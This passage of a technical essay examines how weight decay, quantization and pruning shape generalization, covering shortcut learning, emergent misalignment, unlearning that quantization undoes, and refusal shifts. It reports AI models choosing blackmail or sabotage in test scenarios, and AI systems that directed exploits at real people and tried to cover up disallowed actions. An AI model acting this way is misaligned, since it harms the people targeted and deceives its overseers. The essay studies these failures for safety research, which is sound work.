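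A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version of this method. In networks trained on modular addition and on CIFAR-10, it found features that mattered more to the computation and had fewer interactions than those from principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation. In language models, it did not substantially improve interpretability or reduce the number of interactions. The paper concluded that this version was not suitable for large language models.

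Superposition is a likely reason. A layer has only as many axes as dimensions, so if a language model stores many more features than that in the layer, no choice of axes can give each feature its own, even after every unused direction is removed.

A low learning coefficient doesn't indicate that a network is easy to read, either. The sparse and dense versions of the rank-1 matrix product described earlier have the same λ, but the sparse version is much easier to read. Weight-sparse training limits the number of nonzero weights, which rules out most of the equivalent solutions that weight decay allows.

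Some of the same researchers later looked for structure in the weights without restricting themselves to a single set of axes. They split a network's weights into a sum of simpler components and looked for a small number that account for each output. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that such components could have recognizable functions even in networks whose individual weights do not, such as the dense models they tested.

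## Choosing settings to obtain better-generalizing behavior

A network with readable circuits can still behave badly on inputs unlike its training data, so a developer may also want settings that favor good behavior in new situations. But weight decay favors small weights, rounding favors solutions that need few bits, and pruning favors those that need few connections, whether or not these are the solutions the developer wants. In modular addition, the intended rule had the smaller weight norm once there was enough training data. In other tasks, a shortcut can need smaller weights, fewer bits or fewer connections than the intended rule. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in most of the training data but not in general.

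### When the shortcut is cheaper

Suppose a network must assign each photo a label y of +1 or −1. The intended feature is reliable but faint, with x₁ = 0.1y. The shortcut, perhaps the background, is strong, with x₂ = y. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained with squared loss. The weights (10, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, but their squared norms are 100 and 1, respectively.

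Weak decay leads to the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which is w₁ = 0.099 and w₂ = 0.99. The shortcut then supplies 99% of the output, and the network misclassifies every new photo with a misleading background. Turning decay off does not help, because every training example moves the weights along the line through zero and (0.1, 1), so gradient descent from zero ends at the same solution.

Counterexamples in the training data can reverse the order. Let q be the share of training photos in which x₂ = −y. Without decay, even a tiny q leaves the intended feature as the only perfect fit. With a penalty of μ(w₁² + w₂²), setting the derivatives to zero shows that the network classifies the counterexamples correctly only if

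4q(1 − q) > μ(99 − 200q).

| Weight decay μ | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 19% |

In this example, stronger decay helps preserve the shortcut. With μ = 0.001 and 1% counterexamples, the network is right on 99% of its training data and wrong on every counterexample. Stopping training early has a similar effect because, with 1% counterexamples and no decay, the network learns the shortcut about 2,600 times as fast as it later replaces it with the intended feature.

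More varied data can also lead weight decay to favor the intended feature. Suppose there are k kinds of background, each photo contains only one, and each kind needs its own weight. Relying on backgrounds then requires a squared norm of k, while relying on the intended feature still requires 100. Once k exceeds 100, the intended feature requires the smaller norm, so decay favors it, just as it favors a general rule over a long lookup table.

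### Strong decay with worst-group training

Weight decay can help a great deal if the training objective also penalizes the shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned ResNet-50 image classifiers on two datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the network must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, it must identify hair color, which correlates with gender. The smallest groups are waterbirds on land (1.2% of the Waterbirds training images) and blond men (0.9% of the CelebA training images).

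Worst-group training minimizes the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss that ordinary training minimizes. In the example with two weights, any reliance on the shortcut raises the loss of one group, so worst-group training sets w₂ to zero. At μ = 0.001, it gives w₁ = 9.1 no matter how rare the counterexamples are.

A large network can avoid this pressure by memorizing the few training images in the rare group. Both objectives are then close to zero, although the network still relies on the shortcut for new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore raised the L2 penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

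| Training objective | Waterbirds, usual L2 | Waterbirds, strong L2 | CelebA, usual L2 | CelebA, strong L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 60.0% | 21.3% | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group loss | 76.9% | 84.6% | 41.1% | 86.7% |

The same L2 penalty that helped worst-group training made ordinary training worse, especially on Waterbirds. A strongly regularized network cannot fit every training image, and with ordinary training its accuracy on the rare group's training images fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. Average test accuracy stayed above 95% on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the failure.

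The penalty may not work by keeping the norm small. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early instead of raising the penalty, worst-group training reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for ordinary training. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization, so much of the penalty's effect could come through the effective learning rate. With either early stopping or a larger penalty, the network could no longer fit all its training data, and the objective determined which examples it failed to fit.

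The method worked only partly for language. When BERT, a language model, had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a stronger L2 penalty gave similar or worse results on the worst group. Early stopping with worst-group training raised accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%. The method also requires a group label for every training example, so the developer must already know which shortcut to guard against.

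### Heavier decay before fine-tuning

The weight decay used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, can affect how well the model learns later tasks. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models described earlier on six reasoning datasets, five tests of language and common sense, and one safety task. The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss after pretraining with the one that gave the best average reasoning results after fine-tuning.

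| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the best weight decay value after fine-tuning was above the usual 0.1. The advantage of heavier decay persisted when Han and colleagues changed the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, batch size and decay in fine-tuning. The exact best values are less certain, because the team tried only three decay values for the 4-billion-parameter model and four for the longest runs. In both of those groups, the model with a decay of 0.1 came from another research project, so it may have differed in other ways.

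The improvement may occur because heavier decay makes useful information easier to extract. Han and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read the topic or sentiment of a text from a model's internal signals. These classifiers were generally more accurate for models trained with heavier decay, in every layer. Classifier accuracy also correlated with the models' results after fine-tuning, but the experiments could not separate the effect of easier extraction from other effects of decay, such as the lower rank of attention matrices.

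These results concern how well a model learns a new task, which is different from how it behaves in situations its training did not cover. In the longest runs, heavier decay also lowered accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning, from 61% at a decay of 0.1 to 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0. Models that learned new tasks better sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities. Heavier decay improved safety fine-tuning, among other tasks, but a model that adapts more easily might also learn harmful behavior more easily. Han and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning on harmful data.

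### Why a model may learn harmful behavior too broadly

Fine-tuning a model on harmful data from one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first showed this by fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues later built datasets in other areas, such as risky financial advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that a solution that produces bad behavior in general is much easier to reach than one limited to the training topic, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the weights, and a stable solution's loss rises little when its weights are disturbed.

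A small calculation shows how norm pressure could favor the broad solution. Let a model's tendency to give bad advice be b + gd, where b affects every topic and g affects only finance. The topic signal d is 0.5 for financial questions and 0 otherwise. If the training data contain only bad financial advice, fitting them requires b + 0.5g = 1. The narrow solution, g = 2, has a squared norm of 4, while the broad solution, b = 1, has a squared norm of 1. The combination with the smallest norm is b = 0.8 and g = 0.4, so 80% of the tendency carries over to every other topic.

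Adding good answers to questions on other topics makes training favor the narrow solution instead, because those examples require b = 0 and only the narrow solution fits all the data. A penalty on changes in the model's behavior outside finance would have a similar effect. Weight decay alone favors the broad solution, which has the smaller weight norm, even though the developer wants the narrow one. If the broad solution is also more stable, it probably takes up a larger volume of low-loss weights, which would also favor it under the free-energy argument.

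The fine-tuning method affects what weight decay penalizes. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds to them the product of two thin, trained matrices. Weight decay on these matrices favors a low-rank change, as it does with the matrix products in attention heads. A shift shared by all topics could well have a lower rank than one that also depends on the topic. In ordinary fine-tuning, decay shrinks the full weights toward zero, so it does not directly favor a small change from the original model.

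Experiments have not yet shown that weight decay has this effect, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could avoid the broad solution. It reports 29 schedules for one 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on other topics. The largest advantage was small and shrank as they used more test questions, so it was probably mostly noise. All the runs may have reached the same kind of solution, and a different setting might have had a larger effect.

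In most of the study's model and dataset combinations, misalignment on other topics increased as training loss fell. Stronger weight decay could therefore make a model look safer only because it had learned less from the harmful data. The starting model also matters, since its internal signals for a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

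### Rounding can bring back forgotten knowledge

A change to the weights that takes little compute can also be easily undone. Machine unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as the text of a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods. With the methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

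One experiment measured how closely a model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the original text. The table gives the scores for the original model, a model retrained without the novels, and two unlearned models. One was unlearned with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the novels, and the other with preference optimization, which treats them as examples of answers to avoid.

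| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, limited change on other text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimization, with training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Rounding did not raise the retrained model's score, so it cannot add knowledge that a model never had. The unlearned models must still have contained most of what they seemed to have forgotten. In a similar test on news articles, rounding methods that use sample text to reduce rounding error, such as GPTQ, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

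Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to weight changes that are too small relative to the grid's spacing. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights barely move. If the largest weight is 200, their 4-bit grid has a spacing of 25 and their 8-bit grid a spacing of about 1.6. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. On the 8-bit grid, these values round to 29.7 and 32.8, but on the 4-bit grid both round to 25, which erases the change.

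This explains why most of the rounded weights would be the same before and after unlearning, but it may not fully explain why the knowledge returns. A small change can still push a weight across a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points and each moves by 1% of the spacing, about 1% of them will jump by a full step, so the average change is the same as before rounding. But rounding makes the pattern of changes much coarser, which would undo the unlearning if it depends on a precise pattern across many weights, as it may.

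Larger weight changes withstand rounding better than small ones, but they can also damage abilities the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the text to forget. For the preference method, the Harry Potter score then stayed at 0 after 4-bit rounding, compared with 66.0 for the standard version. But before rounding, the model scored 46.1 on knowledge it was supposed to keep, compared with 57.0 for the standard version. With another unlearning method, the same approach reduced scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge almost to zero.

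### Refusal before and after compression

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Some rounded models refuse less often, as we would expect if rounding undid that training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the main quality score improved or fell by no more than about 2 points. Seven of these ten used GPTQ or AWQ, which both use sample text to choose the rounded values.

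The largest drops in refusal may reflect a broader change in the model's answers. For Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, refusal fell by 68 points while the quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, rose by 8 points. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the score may have risen because the style of the answers changed. This result supports Kadadekar's conclusion that quality scores cannot replace safety tests, but it is weaker evidence that the models' general abilities were intact.

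Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used more controls and found shifts in both directions among three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued replies that began with a few words agreeing to a harmful request. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases before 4-bit rounding and 24.2% after. In another test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them before rounding and 34.8% after. The third model showed no significant shift in either test.

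Rounding did not make Llama better at recognizing harm. After rounding, the model also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points.

To test whether any change of the same size would have these effects, Kaya applied other errors to the weights. Some were random or shuffled versions of the rounding error, and one was the rounding error with its sign reversed. The table gives the resulting change in harmful replies or compliance, in percentage points.

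| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random or shuffled errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The direction of each shift thus depended on the particular rounding error. Neither reversed error had a clearly significant effect by itself, but the effect of each differed clearly from that of the real error. Two of the three randomly shuffled errors reduced Llama's compliance by 6 to 7 points, so six examples give only a rough idea of what random changes do.

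A first-order approximation explains this pattern. Let B(w) be the rate of harmful replies for weights w. For a small error u,

B(w + u) ≈ B(w) + ∇B(w)·u.

The training loss rises roughly with the square of the error, because its gradient is zero at a minimum. The gradient of the rate of harmful replies may not be zero there. If it isn't, the rate should shift in proportion to the error, so reversing the error should reverse the shift, and random errors should average out. Kaya found that the shifts were close to linear when the error was scaled from −1 to 2 times its original value.

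The same approximation explains why checking the loss can miss a change in behavior. When Kaya halved the error in Llama, the increase in loss on the original model's own replies fell from 0.038 to 0.005, but compliance was still 5.8 points lower than in the original. A highly degenerate solution doesn't rule this out, because the weights can move far along a flat valley of the training loss while the model's refusals change.

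Low precision is also a poor way to change refusal deliberately, because its effect varies between rounding methods. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen but not the one in Llama. The common Q4_K_M format did not shift refusal in either model, and in Kadadekar's tests it changed refusal by at most 2.7 points.

As with pruned image classifiers, an unchanged average can hide many individual changes. In Kaya's study, even 8-bit rounding, which hardly affected the rates, changed the judgment on 3% to 10% of prompts in the test with a reply already begun. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a similar effect from rounding the signals that a model stores about earlier text, rather than its weights. At 4 bits, the refusal rate of DeepSeek-7B fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, but the model complied with 13.3% of the requests it had previously refused. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B refused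 more requests overall but complied with 12% of those it had previously refused. At 2 bits, refusal fell sharply in most of the models.

### Shaping behavior through the data

Training data can specify the behavior a developer wants, but that behavior may still not carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Claude, Anthropic's language model. In tests that placed the model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

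Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

A dataset of only 3 million tokens matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like examples. In the smaller dataset's examples, the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, whereas in the tests the model itself had to act. The model trained on the smaller dataset also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the answers was essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the rate was 19%.

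Training a model directly on situations like the tests could make it look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training data. As with the shortcut in the bird photos, a narrow solution can satisfy the training examples without including the intended principle.

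Earlier training also influences what a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Developers can therefore choose between solutions that fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and unlike with weight decay, they can describe the one they want.

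These successes do not mean the problem is solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Still, the results of Kutasov and colleagues give more reason to work on the data than on weight decay or precision. Better data reduced misbehavior in several kinds of test, while rounding shifted refusal in directions that neither its precision nor its effect on the loss predicted.

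### How to test the settings fairly

The experiments above vary too many things at once to show whether a setting favors better behavior among solutions that fit the data equally well. A fairer test could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a task with an intended rule and a known shortcut that both fit the training data. Create one version in which the rule has the smaller norm and another in which the shortcut does.
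2. Train networks at several strengths of decay, several precisions and several levels of sparsity, with many random seeds for each. In a separate group, keep the settings fixed and add a few counterexamples to the data.
3. Compare networks with equal loss on the original task, leaving out any weight penalty. Repeat the comparison after equal training time, because networks may need different amounts of training to reach the same loss.
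4. Measure behavior on inputs where the rule and the shortcut give different answers. Keep these inputs, and at least one quite different test, out of every decision about the settings.

Each setting also needs its own control. The control for weight decay is a network trained without decay but with the same effective learning-rate schedule, as in the language-model experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues. The control for rounding is a network with random errors the same size as the rounding errors, and the control for pruning is a network that gets the same extra training but keeps all its weights.

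The number of seeds matters as much as the number of test questions. If accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between two settings with 80% probability takes about 16 networks per setting, while detecting a 10-point difference takes about 4. More test questions cannot make up for too few networks, because they make the accuracy estimate for each network more precise but don't reduce the variation between seeds.

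The test is more informative with two versions of the task, one in which the intended rule has the smaller weight norm and one in which the shortcut does. If decay works by favoring the solution with the smaller norm, stronger decay should improve behavior in the first version and worsen it in the second. An improvement in both would suggest another cause, such as the effective learning rate. If behavior at equal loss changed in neither version, decay would probably have affected how much the networks learned rather than which solution they learned.
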